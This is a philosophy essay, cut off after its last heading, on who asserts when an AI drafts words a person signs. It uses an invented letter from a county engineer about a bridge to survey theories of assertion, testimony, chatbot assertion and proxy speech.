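# Who is asserting when an AI drafts words a person signs

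## What does a person do by asserting something and signing it?

To assert something is to say that it is so in a way that makes the speaker answerable for its being so. Philosophers have studied assertion since Gottlob Frege, around the turn of the twentieth century, separated the content of a sentence from the act of presenting it as true. Much of their work starts from a speaker who chooses her own words. People now put their names to letters, medical replies, sermons, police reports and research papers that an AI system wrote, and it is less clear who, if anyone, is asserting the contents of those texts.

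Take an invented case. A county has closed a road bridge for a few days. The county engineer asks an AI system for a short letter to residents and gets back three sentences:

> I inspected the bridge on Tuesday. It is safe to cross. I am sorry for the disruption.

She signs the letter and the county posts it. She is the signer, since the text goes out under her name, and the AI system that wrote it is the drafter.

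The sentence about Tuesday is a first-person report, so its truth depends on who "I" is. It's true of the engineer if she was under the deck that day and false of a deputy who stayed in the office. "It is safe to cross" is a claim about the bridge, which anyone with the right training could check without knowing who wrote it. If the bridge turns out to have a cracked girder, the sentence needs correcting. John Searle called this a word-to-world direction of fit. In *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts*, he illustrates it with a detective who lists what a shopper buys. If the detective writes "bacon" when the man bought pork chops, the detective can fix the mistake by changing the word, but a shopper whose own list said bacon can't fix his mistake by editing the list.

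"I am sorry for the disruption" expresses a feeling. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on assertion (2007) recounts that J. L. Austin, who founded the general theory of speech acts, grouped apologising with congratulating and cursing, in a different class from stating. Each of these acts presents the speaker as being in some state of mind, such as belief for an assertion or regret for an apology, which philosophers call the act's sincerity condition. A resident could reasonably answer the claim about safety with "How do you know?", but it would be bizarre to answer the apology that way.

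### Four accounts of asserting

Leave the AI out of it for a moment and suppose that the engineer wrote the letter herself. What makes "It is safe to cross" an assertion when she writes it? The words alone can't be the answer, because she could type them to test a printer. MacFarlane (2011), in *What Is Assertion*, makes the point with "Bill will close the window", which a speaker might use to assert something, to make a request or to practise English pronunciation. He sorts theories of assertion into four families. Ball, in *Commitment and Obligation in Speech Act Theory*, shows how two distinctions generate the list:

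| | Looks to what lies behind the utterance | Looks to what the utterance brings about |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Needs no talk of rules or obligations | Asserting is expressing an attitude, namely belief | Asserting is proposing to add information to the common ground |
| Needs talk of rules or obligations | Asserting is making a move that constitutive rules define | Asserting is undertaking a commitment |

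Ball thinks the columns differ mostly in emphasis. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2017) instead lists six main answers, one of which identifies assertions by the declarative sentences people use to make them.

The idea that to assert something is to express a belief goes back at least to Kant. Kent Bach and Robert Harnish made it precise in 1979. On their account, a speaker asserts something by expressing both the belief that it is so and the intention that the hearer believe it too. A speaker expresses an attitude by intending the hearer to take her words as a reason to think she has it, and to recognise that intention. So when the engineer writes "It is safe to cross", she gives residents a reason to think she believes the bridge is safe. She expresses that belief even if she privately expects a bearing to fail, so the account allows for lies. It also helps to explain why "The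 bridge is safe, but I don't believe it is" sounds strange even though both halves could be true. The account is less convincing for stonewalling, because an official who repeats a denial that nobody believes any more, with no hope of changing anyone's mind, still seems to be asserting it.

Searle held that the constitutive rule of assertion is that it counts as an undertaking that things really are as the speaker presents them. People often file him under this heading because another of his rules is that the speaker believes what she asserts. The Stanford Encyclopedia treats his view as mixed, and Ball puts him with the commitment theorists.

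On Timothy Williamson's account, the engineer must know what she asserts, not just believe it. He proposed in 1996 that a single rule defines assertion: "One must: assert p only if one knows p." The evidence comes largely from how people talk. Turri, who defends the rule, points out that "How do you know?" is ordinarily a fair response to an assertion, and that people dodge a question by saying they don't know the answer. It also seems wrong to tell a friend flatly that her lottery ticket lost when the draw has taken place but nobody has seen the result, however long the odds against her ticket were. Similarly, if the engineer had never gone near the bridge and knew only that 99 in 100 of the county's bridges pass inspection, she might do well to bet on this one, but it would have been wrong for her to write "It is safe to cross".

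A speaker who breaks the rule has still made an assertion, though an improper one. Williamson holds that it is an assertion because the rule applies to it.

Suppose that the engineer inspects the bridge thoroughly but misses a flaw in the steel that no inspection could have found. The bridge isn't safe, so she didn't know that it was, and she broke Williamson's rule. Williamson can say that she acted reasonably and that nobody should blame her. His critics ask why, in that case, the rule isn't to assert only what you have good justification for believing. Experimenters have tried to settle this by asking ordinary people. Turri's 2013 study described Maria, whose inventory wrongly lists a 1990 Rolex in her watch collection, and asked whether she should tell a guest that she has one. Most participants said no, which favours rules that demand truth. Kevin Reuter and Peter Brössel then noticed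 that Maria knew her inventory was sometimes mistaken, and that asking what she "should" say differs from asking what she is permitted to say. When they changed both features, most participants gave the opposite answer. Markus Kneer's experiments, conducted in more than one country, also favoured justification over knowledge. On present evidence, most people would probably say that the engineer was entitled to write what she wrote.

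A more basic complaint is also that Williamson's rule may give the condition for asserting properly while leaving open what the engineer did when she asserted. In chess, you may castle only if neither your king nor your rook has moved, but someone who knew only that rule would not know what castling is. Ball takes this worry from MacFarlane and tries to answer it by treating assertion as a commitment that one honours by knowing.

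Robert Stalnaker starts from the conversation instead. At any point the parties take certain things for granted, their common ground, and this leaves a set of possibilities open. Before the letter arrives, the bridge is safe in some of these possibilities and unsafe in others. By asserting that the bridge is safe, the engineer proposes to rule out the possibilities in which it isn't. Once residents accept this, they can discuss bus routes without returning to whether the bridge is safe. One of Stalnaker's rules is that a proposition worth asserting must be true in some of the open possibilities but not all of them. If everyone already took the bridge to be safe, the engineer's assertion would change nothing.

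Stalnaker didn't offer this as a definition of assertion, and it wouldn't work as one. Saying "Let's assume for the traffic plan that the bridge is safe" removes the same possibilities as asserting that the bridge is safe, but the speaker hasn't vouched for the bridge. The missing element may be a commitment by the speaker, which can also enter the common ground. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics*, Barney tells Betty that he'll feed the cat, and it becomes common ground between them that he has undertaken to feed it.

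Commitment theorists explain assertion in terms of that kind of undertaking. On Robert Brandom's account, the engineer who writes her sentence takes on a duty to defend it against legitimate challenges, and she authorises residents to pass it on, along with whatever follows from it. A bus company can tell its drivers that the route is open and refer doubters back to her. On MacFarlane's version, instead of defending the claim, she may withdraw it or defer to another asserter on whose testimony she relied, such as a laboratory that tested the steel. Saying "the AI wrote that sentence" could count as deferring to another asserter only if an AI system can be an asserter.

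Ball sets out one of the better arguments for this family of views, which is based on withdrawal. Suppose the engineer finds a crack on Friday and retracts her assertion. She can't undo having vouched for the bridge, but she stops standing behind it from Friday onward. Her original act must therefore have put something in force that lasted until she ended it.

Scholars have understood "commitment" in different ways (Marsili 2024). The American philosopher C. S. Peirce took it to be chiefly a liability to penalties if the claim proves false, while Brandom stresses the duty to give reasons. Peter Pagin objects that a person could commit to a claim without asserting it, for example by saying "I hereby commit myself to the truth of the proposition that the bridge is safe". Ball argues that if the engineer lied, the bus company had no right to repeat her claim. The company has an excuse, but people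 need excuses only when they have done something wrong.

When an honest and competent engineer writes her own letter saying the bridge is safe, every family of theories counts her as asserting it. She believes the bridge is safe, she knows it, residents accept it from her, and she has to answer for it. The choice between theories starts to matter when some of these features are present without the others.

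### Animator, author, principal

"The speaker" can also refer to more than one role. In *Forms of Talk*, the sociologist Goffman (1981) thought the term too crude for serious work and divided it into three roles. The animator produces the utterance, which in speech means being the person whose mouth is moving. The author selects the sentiments and the words that express them. The principal is the party whose position the words establish, "someone who is committed to what the words say". A single term seems good enough in ordinary talk because one person fills all three roles. When the engineer tells a neighbour that the bridge is fine, for example, she speaks the words, chooses them and is committed to what they say.

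Institutions often divide the roles among different people. Goodwin and Goodwin (2004) point out in *Participation* that a press secretary may read out words that a speechwriter composed and for which a head of state is responsible. Goffman's own example is the simultaneous interpreter, who voices the words of a speaker who may have got them from somebody else. Ball uses a translator to show why the distinction matters. If the translated claim is false, the listener has no grounds for rebuking the translator, who uttered it but did not assert it.

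Goffman used "principal" in something close to the legal sense, to mean a person acting in a particular capacity. The engineer writes the letter as county engineer, so it doesn't commit her to views she might hold as a private citizen, such as that the bridge is ugly or the closure is a waste of money. A principal in this sense often speaks for a "we", so the letter may commit the county as well as her.

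When an AI system drafts the letter, the AI is roughly the author and the engineer the principal. The animator hardly matters for a letter. But Goffman's author selects both the sentiments and the words, and drafting can divide those tasks between the engineer and the AI. Two different instructions could lead to the same letter. If the engineer typed "tell residents I inspected it Tuesday, it's safe, and apologise", she selected the sentiments and the AI selected the words. If she typed "write something about the bridge reopening", the AI selected both, and it chose to express the regret in the last sentence before she did.

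The three roles don't settle who is asserting either. With them we can say that the author and the principal are different parties, but not what a person has to do to become the principal of words she didn't write. That is usually modelled on spokespeople and ghostwriters. One such model is proxy assertion, in which one party asserts something through another who is authorised to speak for it.

### Evidence, or someone's word

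A resident who reads the letter and drives across has relied on testimony, which is an assertion considered as a source of belief or knowledge for its recipient. What entitled her to believe it?

One answer is that the resident treated the letter as evidence, much as she would treat a reading on a gauge. Engineers are usually right about bridges, and this one would lose her job if she wrongly called the bridge safe, so her writing "It is safe to cross" makes it likely that the bridge is safe. Accounts that reduce testimony to the hearer's own experience and inference give this answer.

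Moran (2005), in *Getting Told and Being Believed*, thinks this leaves out what makes testimony distinctive. He separates believing a statement from believing the speaker, and argues that telling someone something offers them a different kind of reason from ordinary evidence. The speaker's words are a reason to believe because she openly assumes responsibility for their truth. This is the assurance view, on which the speaker invites the hearer to rely on her word. In an example from Nickel, a person who believes Frost's claim that Shakespeare's diaries are not in the library takes Frost's word for it rather than weighing the claim with the rest of the evidence.

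A photograph can be evidence of something the photographer didn't mean to record. Boyer (2019), in *La parole donnée*, a review of Moran's later book, recalls the photographer in Antonioni's film *Blow-Up*, who enlarges a picture and finds that he has photographed a murder. A court could treat the enlargement as proof in its own right. Similarly, if the resident saw the engineer drive her own children across the bridge, she'd have excellent evidence that the engineer thinks it safe, perhaps better than the letter. But the engineer would have told her nothing. If the bridge then failed, the resident could be horrified by the engineer's judgment, but she couldn't say the engineer had given her word that it was safe.

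The assurance view is strongest in explaining that complaint. It has trouble with the step from "she takes responsibility" to "so it's probably true". Putriningrum, in *The Importance of Sincerity*, argues that assurance alone is weak support, since even a speaker's sincerity doesn't guarantee access to her commitment to her own words. A defender of assurance can reply that giving one's word supplies a reason, whose strength depends on further facts about the speaker. This seems right, but it concedes a good deal to the evidence view. A sensible resident wants an engineer who stands behind the claim and is also usually correct about bridges.

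On the evidence view, a resident who receives a letter drafted by an AI should care how reliably the whole process, including the software, produces true sentences about bridges. On the assurance view, she should first ask who is giving her their word.

### What the signature adds

Before the engineer signs, the three sentences are text in a file. They have content and the grammatical form of a report, a claim and an apology, but she hasn't told anyone anything. Her signature changes that in three ways.

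A signature shows the reader who "I" is meant to be. In a face-to-face conversation, the listener can see who is talking. But someone who reads "I inspected the bridge on Tuesday" on an unsigned sheet of paper learns at most that somebody is supposed to have inspected it.

A signature also marks endorsement, the adoption of words that someone or something else composed. Ludwig's *Proxy Assertion* helps explain how a mark in ink can do this by distinguishing things that work because of how they are built, such as guns, from things that work only because people collectively accept them, such as banknotes. Signatures are of the second kind. If a homeowner gives someone a power of attorney to sell her house, the agent's signature at the closing counts as the homeowner's sale. What a signature does therefore depends on the practice around it. A notary who stamps an agreement has witnessed it and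 given it official standing, but nobody takes her to have promised to carry out its terms. The engineer's name under "It is safe to cross" counts as vouching for the bridge because residents and officials understand letters from county engineers that way.

A signature also identifies a person whom readers can hold to account. On Ludwig's account, an asserter permits her audience to rely both on what she asserts and on her acting in accordance with it. They may call her to account if she turns out not to have believed it, or if she behaves as though it were false. A resident who hears the deck creak can write to the engineer who signed and ask how she knows, and the engineer then has to give grounds or take the claim back. The commitment literature has long compared asserting to signing a contract that makes the speaker responsible for the truth of what she said.

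The engineer's signature doesn't show whether she studied the draft or signed it unread. Endorsement also doesn't work equally well for all three sentences. Any engineer with adequate grounds could adopt the claim that the bridge is safe from a colleague, a template or a machine, and it would be as good an assertion as if she had written it herself. "I inspected the bridge on Tuesday" can be true over her name only if she inspected it that day, however carefully she checked the draft. Her signature can make the apology hers in the sense that residents may treat her as having apologised. Whether she regrets the disruption is a separate matter, which she may not have considered before the draft supplied the sentence.

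## Could the AI itself be the one asserting?

Suppose that instead of waiting for the engineer's letter, a resident asks the chatbot on the county's website whether the bridge is safe, and it answers, "Yes, it is safe to cross." Nobody at the county wrote that sentence or read it before she did. If anyone told her the bridge was safe, the chatbot is the obvious candidate.

Philosophers disagree about whether chatbots assert anything and about how widely that view is held. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, find few theorists who accept that chatbots assert, while Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, counts many. The totals depend partly on whether you include people who think machines do something close to asserting but call it something else.

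The argument that the AI itself is asserting is based largely on behaviour. If the resident challenges the chatbot, it will usually offer reasons, or withdraw the claim if she shows that it is wrong. Commitment theorists expect much the same of a person who asserts something. Williams and Bayne also point out that people already treat some chatbot outputs as presenting facts and others not. For example, lawyers complain when a chatbot makes up a court case, but parents don't complain when it makes up a dragon for a bedtime story.

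### Function and sanction

*AI assertion* (Butlin and Viebahn, 2025) gives one of the more careful arguments that the AI could not be the one asserting. It sets two requirements for an asserter. The first is that the asserter's outputs have a descriptive function, which means roughly that they are supposed to be true or informative.

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a vast collection of text. A model with only this pre-training fails the first requirement. Given "The old bridge is", it might continue with "falling down" because people often write that, and this would be a good continuation by the only standard used in training. Developers then usually fine-tune the model, which means training it further towards a narrower goal. If that goal is correctness, or groundedness (roughly, keeping to what the sources support), a false answer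 fails at what the outputs are for. Butlin and Viebahn allow that such a model may meet the first requirement.

But a fuel gauge is also meant to be accurate, and few people think it asserts that the tank is half full. The second requirement is that an asserter be open to sanction by the agents it interacts with. Butlin and Viebahn derive this from the idea that assertion is a social practice governed by norms. As Williams and Bayne present the argument, being open to sanction requires that others keep track of your credibility, that you are sensitive to their doing so, and that losing credibility is bad for you. The engineer easily meets these conditions, because residents will remember if she gets the bridge wrong, she knows they will, and she could lose the job over it.

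Chatbots meet the first of these conditions, since users learn which ones to believe. Some may meet the second, because human raters judge a model's answers during fine-tuning and those judgments shape its later outputs. But chatbots fail the third. To show why it matters, Butlin and Viebahn imagine a thermometer with a button that people press when a reading is wrong. After enough presses, it cleans and recalibrates itself. People are tracking its credibility and it responds to them, but it would be odd to say that they had punished it or that it had been asserting anything. Butlin and Viebahn think the thermometer lacks interests. They don't offer a theory of interests, but they suggest that to have them a system would probably have to be conscious or care about something in itself or its surroundings. They see little reason to think current chatbots meet either requirement.

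### Retraining, restriction and withdrawal

Companies do take action against models that get things wrong. Does any of it count as a sanction?

Suppose the bridge was unsafe and the developer retrains the chatbot. This is very similar to what happens to the thermometer. The model's later outputs change because of its earlier mistakes, but that is also true of anything that someone repairs. An engineer whose employer sends her on a refresher course hasn't necessarily been punished either. It depends on whether taking the course means losing something she cares about.

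Retraining also isn't something the resident can do, and Butlin and Viebahn ask whether the agents who deal with a system can sanction it. She can press a thumbs-down button, which may influence a later version of the model. She can also correct the chatbot directly, but Leighton (2026) notes in *Do LLMs Speak?* that the correction may last only as long as the conversation, and someone who asks the same question in a new one may get the same error. Leighton doesn't think giving the chatbot a memory would be enough. It would also have to treat what it said before as binding on what it says next.

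The county could instead restrict the chatbot by blocking all questions about bridges, much as it might take a careless engineer off inspections. The engineer would lose standing and perhaps pay, but it isn't clear what the chatbot would lose by getting fewer questions. Withdrawing it altogether looks more like a dismissal, but the company that sold it would most plainly suffer. That is some reason to hold the company answerable for the chatbot's outputs, but it doesn't make the chatbot an asserter.

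So if models have no interests, these measures don't enable them to meet the sanction requirement for assertion. The measures also don't show that models lack interests, and the argument depends almost entirely on whether models have them. If a model consistently acted to protect its own reputation, people would disagree about whether it cared about that reputation, and Butlin and Viebahn offer little to settle the disagreement.

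Small children are a further difficulty. Williams and Bayne observe that there is no robust sense in which losing credibility is bad for a toddler, although she can learn from being told "that's not a dinosaur, that's a rhinoceros". When a toddler who has been out all day answers "zoo!", it's hard to say whether she has asserted that she went to the zoo. Williams and Bayne call this proto-assertion. She has some features of an asserter, some only partly, much as an infant who manages a few hesitant steps is on the way to being a walker. They put chatbots in the same category, though with a different mix of features, and exclude the thermometer because it can't explain or defend its readings. This seems a fair description of chatbots, but the resident can't tell from it whether she has anybody's word about the bridge.

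### Missing beliefs and missing respect

Other philosophers deny that chatbots assert because they think chatbots lack the mental states that asserting requires. In *Authorship and ChatGPT*, van Woudenberg, Ranalli and Bracker (2024) imagine a student called Alice who gets an A+ for a paper that ChatGPT wrote. If Alice had written it, her teacher could ask what she meant by a sentence and expect her to regret an unkind one. They think the teacher can't expect this of anyone when ChatGPT is the source. On their view, ChatGPT has no knowledge, belief or intention, can't take responsibility for a text, and can't perform illocutionary acts, which are the things people do in saying something, such as promising and asserting.

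They add that truth is not a design principle of ChatGPT, so any true sentence it produces is an unintended by-product. This is hard to reconcile with Butlin and Viebahn's view that some fine-tuned models may meet their first requirement. Their view seems more plausible, because when a developer trains a model to give correct answers and discards versions that give fewer of them, the model's true sentences are an intended result.

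The claim that models have no beliefs is also open to doubt. Williams and Bayne describe an experiment by Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark, who found directions in the internal activity of two LLaMA models that tracked whether a statement was true. When they shifted the activity along those directions, the models treated false statements as true and true ones as false. An internal state that tracks the truth and affects the output does part of what a belief does. Researchers still disagree about how much results like this show.

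Almotahari doesn't want the question to depend on beliefs. He notes that a defender of machine assertion can admit that chatbots have none, call what they do "quasi-assertion", and still insist that the resident learns about the bridge from a chatbot in the same way as she would from a person. He tries to show that she doesn't learn it in the same way. A person who successfully passes on knowledge by giving her word is being cooperative, which involves what Almotahari calls discursive respect, a disposition to give proper weight to what the other person wants from the conversation and to act accordingly. An entity incapable of this respect can't pass on knowledge in that way, so it can't assert. A liar can still assert, because the argument concerns what a speaker is able to do, and the liar was able to cooperate.

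Almotahari thinks chatbots are incapable of discursive respect. He quotes the philosopher John Haugeland's complaint that "computers don't give a damn", but his own argument is about what people owe. In a joint project, someone who benefits from another's respect and gives none back is mooching. So if the chatbot had discursive respect for the resident, she would owe it respect in return. Almotahari says she owes it none, and concludes that it has no such respect for her. The argument is ingenious, but I doubt it would persuade anyone who wasn't already convinced.

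 Someone who thinks that chatbots do give weight to their users' goals could run it backwards and conclude that people owe chatbots something.

Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, goes further and holds that the outputs of existing chatbots have no literal meaning, because the systems have no communicative intentions and follow no linguistic conventions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, reach the same conclusion on the grounds that the models lack the right intentions. Mallory must then explain how somebody can learn from Siri that the capital of Burkina Faso is Ouagadougou. He answers that users play a game of make-believe in which the chatbot is a character who speaks, and that people can learn real facts from make-believe. For example, if you hear that the town of Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot, you pretend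 that Italy is a boot and find out where Crotone is. Williams and Bayne object that, on this account, a chatbot differs from a calculator only in being a better prop.

Even if Mallory is right, the engineer still asserts what her letter says. He borrows a case from the philosopher Kendall Walton, in which cracks in a rock happen to spell the start of a story about three bears. Suppose the cracks spelled "It is safe to cross" instead. If the engineer photographed them, signed the photograph and posted it to residents, she would have asserted that the bridge is safe, even if the words meant nothing before she used them.

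### Views that grant machines more

In *Artificial Speech and Its Authors*, Nickel (2013) coined the term "speech actant" for any original source of a message, human or otherwise. One of his examples is a program that uses a baby's history and instrument readings to compose a morning update for a doctor in intensive care. No person wrote the update. A thermometer isn't a speech actant because it doesn't combine information from different sources, and neither is a translation program, because it only passes on a message that somebody else formulated.

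By Nickel's distinction, the AI system did something close to translation if the engineer typed the detailed instruction, but it contributed a good deal of the message if she only asked for "something about the bridge reopening". Originating a message doesn't make the system responsible for it, though. Nickel leaves it to law or convention to assign responsibility to a person or company for which the machine is a proxy speaker.

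Freiman and Miller (2020), in *Can Artificial Entities Assert?*, ask why an airport announcement should be an assertion when an employee makes it but not when a computer does. They call the computer's version quasi-testimony. For an output to qualify, the machine's designers must have built it to produce outputs that come across much as testimony does, and the output must conform to a norm sufficiently like the one for human testimony in the same setting. Freiman and Miller list four ways machines still differ from people: they aren't playful, they stick to scripts and can't easily change context, they make different kinds of errors, and they have no moral worth. The first two differences no longer hold for chatbots. Moral worth is close to what Butlin and Viebahn mean by interests, and to what Almotahari thinks people would owe a machine that respected them.

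Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever predict in *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) that current theories of assertion will turn out to be too centred on humans. They don't develop a replacement theory, and one of them doubts that assertion is a useful category at all. Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, would rather keep the concept of testimony as it is and model AI systems as if they were human testifiers where that helps us work out when to rely on them.

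Leighton thinks looking for a single verdict is a mistake. He separates norm-sensitivity, which is adjusting to the norms of a practice, from norm-responsibility, which is recognising that those norms bind you and owning your commitments. A chatbot shows norm-sensitivity when a user says they meant Paris, Texas, and it apologises and starts again with the right town. Leighton counts this as real participation in language, but he holds that current models have no norm-responsibility. He also warns that if people confuse the two, developers and the institutions that use their models could avoid answering for the harm they do. Marsili, in *Rethinking Assertion in the Age of AI*, likewise argues that machine utterances satisfy different conceptions of assertion to different degrees.

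Whether a chatbot can assert depends on which theory of human assertion we apply. On Stalnaker's account, the chatbot's "Yes, it is safe to cross" is a good candidate, since the resident can accept it and go on to ask about bus routes. On the belief account, the answer depends on how belief-like the model's internal states are. On the commitment account, the chatbot's ability to defend and withdraw claims is relevant, but it is an open question whether anyone can hold it to this claim tomorrow. If asserting requires making yourself answerable, the doubts about whether chatbots have interests and can be responsible to norms are good reasons to think that present chatbots fall short, however well they do on the other accounts.

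### Answering a question and drafting a letter

All of this is about a chatbot that answers in its own name. Even if such a chatbot makes assertions, it wouldn't follow that an AI system asserts anything when it drafts a letter for the engineer to sign.

The engineer's deputy can certainly make assertions, but he wouldn't be making one if he drafted her words in the AI's place. Suppose he types "I inspected the bridge on Tuesday" into a draft for her, having spent Tuesday in the office himself. He hasn't lied about where he was, because "I" refers to the engineer. Residents have no reason to ask him how he knows the bridge is safe, since he never told them it was. If he hears about a crack on Friday, he ought to warn the engineer, but he has no claim of his own to withdraw.

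Now suppose the inspection results are late, so she asks him for two letters, one reopening the bridge and one keeping it closed. He writes both. If drafting were asserting, he would have told residents both that the bridge is safe and that it isn't. But he has told them nothing, and the engineer will throw one letter away.

A drafter doesn't assert the contents because, like someone reading aloud, he doesn't present them as his own claim. *Assertion and Belief* (2026) treats reading as an act with its own norm, which is to say what is on the page whether or not you believe it, and likens it to quoting, reciting and acting a part. Unlike a reader, a drafter chooses the words, but choosing words for another person to use isn't vouching for them. Leighton makes the related point that when a user asks a model for an email, the communicative intentions are plainly present but needn't be inside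 the model.

An AI system that could assert would be in the deputy's position. It could pass both of Butlin and Viebahn's tests when it answers questions and still not assert what is in the letter. A draft is meant to be something the engineer can use, and one of her two letters was always going to be false. Residents also can't sanction the system for the letter if they deal only with the engineer and don't know the system exists.

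A draft can also inform the person who asked for it, which complicates the answer. Suppose the engineer gives only the short instruction, and the draft includes a line dating the bridge to 1931. She didn't know the date and assumes it's right. If a human assistant had made it up, he would have misled her, even though he had told residents nothing. So if AI systems can assert, they may sometimes assert parts of a draft to the user. "I inspected the bridge on Tuesday" is probably not one of those parts, since she already knows whether she did.

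The first question comes back when a text goes out under the AI's own name and no person signs it.

Anthropic has adopted a version of this distinction for its own models. Its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026 and used in training, applies norms of honesty to Claude's sincere assertions. If a user asks Claude to brainstorm, argue one side of a case, write something persuasive or play a role, Anthropic doesn't count the result as lying. A letter for the engineer to sign seems to belong with these. This is one developer's position on how its model should behave, and training a model to follow it doesn't show that the model has beliefs to be sincere about. The rule also doesn't make every draft acceptable. If Claude had reason to think the bridge was unsafe, the objection to writing "It is safe to cross" for the engineer would be that residents might get hurt, whether or not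 Claude had told them anything.

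## Is an AI drafter like a spokesperson or a ghostwriter?

The deputy who drafts the engineer's letter tells residents nothing, yet they still receive someone's assurance that the bridge is safe. The jobs of spokesperson and ghostwriter suggest how that happens. A spokesperson addresses the public for someone else, while a ghostwriter supplies words for someone else to use. An AI drafter resembles both. Which comparison is better matters because a person can disown more of what her spokesperson said than of what she signed herself.

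Ludwig gives a detailed account of the spokesperson. In March 2017 Donald Trump accused Barack Obama of tapping his phones during the 2016 election campaign. Obama answered through his spokesperson, Kevin Lewis, who stated that neither Obama nor any White House official under him had ever ordered surveillance of a US citizen. The denial was Obama's even though Lewis spoke it. This is a proxy assertion, in which Obama is the principal and Lewis is the proxy.

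For this to work, Obama had to authorise Lewis to speak for him. The audience also had to understand and accept the practice of speaking through spokespeople, and to know that Lewis was Obama's. Ludwig calls the job of spokesperson a status role. Like a judge, a spokesperson can do the job only because people collectively accept that she holds it. A $20 bill also depends on people accepting it, but a spokesperson has to act intentionally to fulfil her role.

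When these conditions hold, the proxy's words commit the principal just as his own would, even if he is asleep or dead when she speaks them. Ludwig still doesn't count this as assertion in the basic sense, which he thinks a person must do without acting through anyone else, as with smiling. The word has one extended sense in "Obama asserted through his spokesperson", which describes what Obama arranged, and another in "Lewis asserted on Obama's behalf", which describes what Lewis did.

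The denial is sincere only if Obama himself believes it. Ludwig illustrates this with a spokesman for Richard Nixon, who said that nobody had put a decision about a Mr Fitzgerald before the president. The spokesman may well have thought this was false. If so, Ludwig says, it was Nixon who knowingly spread a falsehood, and nobody accuses the spokesman of lying. To be sincere himself, the spokesman only had to believe he was asserting what Nixon wanted to assert through him. This may be too lenient on spokespeople. Many of us would blame one who knowingly passed on a lie, though perhaps for helping Nixon lie rather than for lying himself.

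### When the spokesperson chooses the words

Lewis repeated a prepared statement, but a spokesperson who takes questions has to find her own words. Her principal explains his views and leaves the wording to her. Ludwig likens her to a ghostwriter in this respect.

In a 2015 interview about defeating the Islamic State, Marie Harf of the US State Department said, "I think there's a few stages here." She described the current stage as taking the group's leaders and fighters off the battlefield. A reporter could fairly write that the Obama administration had a plan with several stages, but it would be silly to write that the administration claimed Harf thought there were a few stages. On Ludwig's account, the principal is committed to the gist, which is roughly what the principal intended to convey or what follows straightforwardly from it.

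The principal can disavow the rest, including anything his spokesperson says that is outside the authority he gave her or more detailed than he intended. When Trump's press secretary, Sean Spicer, said in 2017 that even Hitler hadn't sunk to using chemical weapons, people didn't take the administration to be committed to the claim. A principal who disavows a remark denies that he ever stood behind it. This differs from retracting a claim, as the engineer would if she found a crack on Friday.

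The person the spokesperson represents can also endorse the remark afterwards. He then stands behind it as if he had intended it all along, although Ludwig notes that this doesn't change the past. In many settings his silence may be enough, as long as he clearly knows what the spokesperson said and has had a chance to object.

The rules leave some room for abuse. Another of Trump's spokespeople, Sarah Huckabee Sanders, said in an interview that she didn't believe Obama's denial, and also that she couldn't speak for the president on whether he believed the accusation. Ludwig thinks that viewers would take the first remark as the administration's view, and that the second let the administration disown it later. An official can disown an awkward sentence in much the same way by blaming her AI system.

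### Machines as proxies

Several philosophers have suggested that machines speak for people in roughly this way. Nickel, as Williams and Bayne describe his model, compares such a machine to an eight-year-old girl whose father sends her to the shop for flour. She speaks, but he is responsible for the request.

*What Might Machines Mean?* (Green and Michel 2022) starts with an official who writes to tell a Missouri taxpayer that she owes another $198. The state taxes people by a general rule, so it is already committed to demanding whatever sum the rule gives for her. The official only carries out that commitment. Green and Michel argue that he can therefore demand the money on the state's behalf without the elaborate intentions about his reader's state of mind that philosophers usually require of a speaker.

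Green and Michel then replace the official with a machine. Cameras record a driver doing 100 km/h where the limit is 80, and a system sends him a €50 fine in the municipality's name, with a note that the letter was generated automatically and is valid without a signature. They doubt that a system this simple asserts anything. They also imagine a police robot that asks drivers about their circumstances and chooses between a warning and a fine. They think its behaviour would be complex enough to justify explaining it by beliefs and objectives, and that it could then perform speech acts for the police department, provided it kept within the department's commitments. They presented the robot as a technological possibility, not as something anyone had built.

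The bridge letter would fit this pattern if a system applied a county rule that every bridge reopens once it passes inspection. The apology fits less well. Green and Michel doubt that their approach extends to acts that require a feeling to be sincere, since a machine that can't feel regret can't sincerely apologise. But if the machine is only a proxy, presumably the principal is the one who has to feel regret.

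If an AI drafter is like a spokesperson, it is unclear who its principal is. Green and Michel describe machines as proxies for their human creators, which sounds odd for the letter because the people who built the AI system have no position on the bridge. In *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, Löhr makes a similar point about the companies that sell chatbots. He imagines a future version of Amazon's assistant Alexa that adapts to its owner. If she orders chocolate through it and gets socks, Amazon owes her an apology. But if Alexa wrongly tells her that the sun is shining, Löhr thinks she can't hold Amazon to that claim, because Amazon sold her a device it openly described as still learning. Amazon is responsible for the product without being committed to each sentence it generates. Williams and Bayne also object that typical conversations with chatbots have no clear principal.

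These objections are weaker against the proxy account of the bridge letter than against the proxy account of chatbots. A person signed the letter, and its readers never accepted a manual warning that its author was still learning.

It also remains unclear whether an AI system can be a spokesperson at all. Ludwig reserves the role for beings that act intentionally. Green and Michel reply that a principal can appoint anything as a proxy, whatever its mental abilities, but they concede that appointment alone is enough only for acts performed by a fixed convention. They don't think asserting and warning are such acts, so they gave their police robot beliefs and objectives.

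A county could commit itself to some statements without an agent. Its official seal commits it to documents because people accept the seal, though nobody thinks the seal acts intentionally. Residents could accept letters from a particular computer system in the same way. This seems good enough for a letter that applies a rule, but it works less well if the system has to decide what the engineer would want to tell people.

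Butlin and Viebahn distinguish two kinds of proxy. Someone who reads out a script is a conduit for another person's assertion. A proxy who is free to interpret her principal can be seen as making her own assertions about what he believes, and people can sanction her if she gets him wrong. Williams and Bayne turn this distinction into a dilemma for the view that chatbots are proxies. If chatbots are conduits, they are no different from talking clocks, though Arora's version of the view does count talking clocks as proxy asserters. If chatbots are interpreters, they need the abilities that sceptics about AI assertion say they lack.

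It would be fine for the bridge letter if the AI system were only a conduit, since we want to know how the engineer asserts something. But a system that composes a letter from a vague instruction is interpreting her. If it can't make assertions about her views, nobody has vouched that the letter expresses them until she does so herself.

### Four ways to send the same letter

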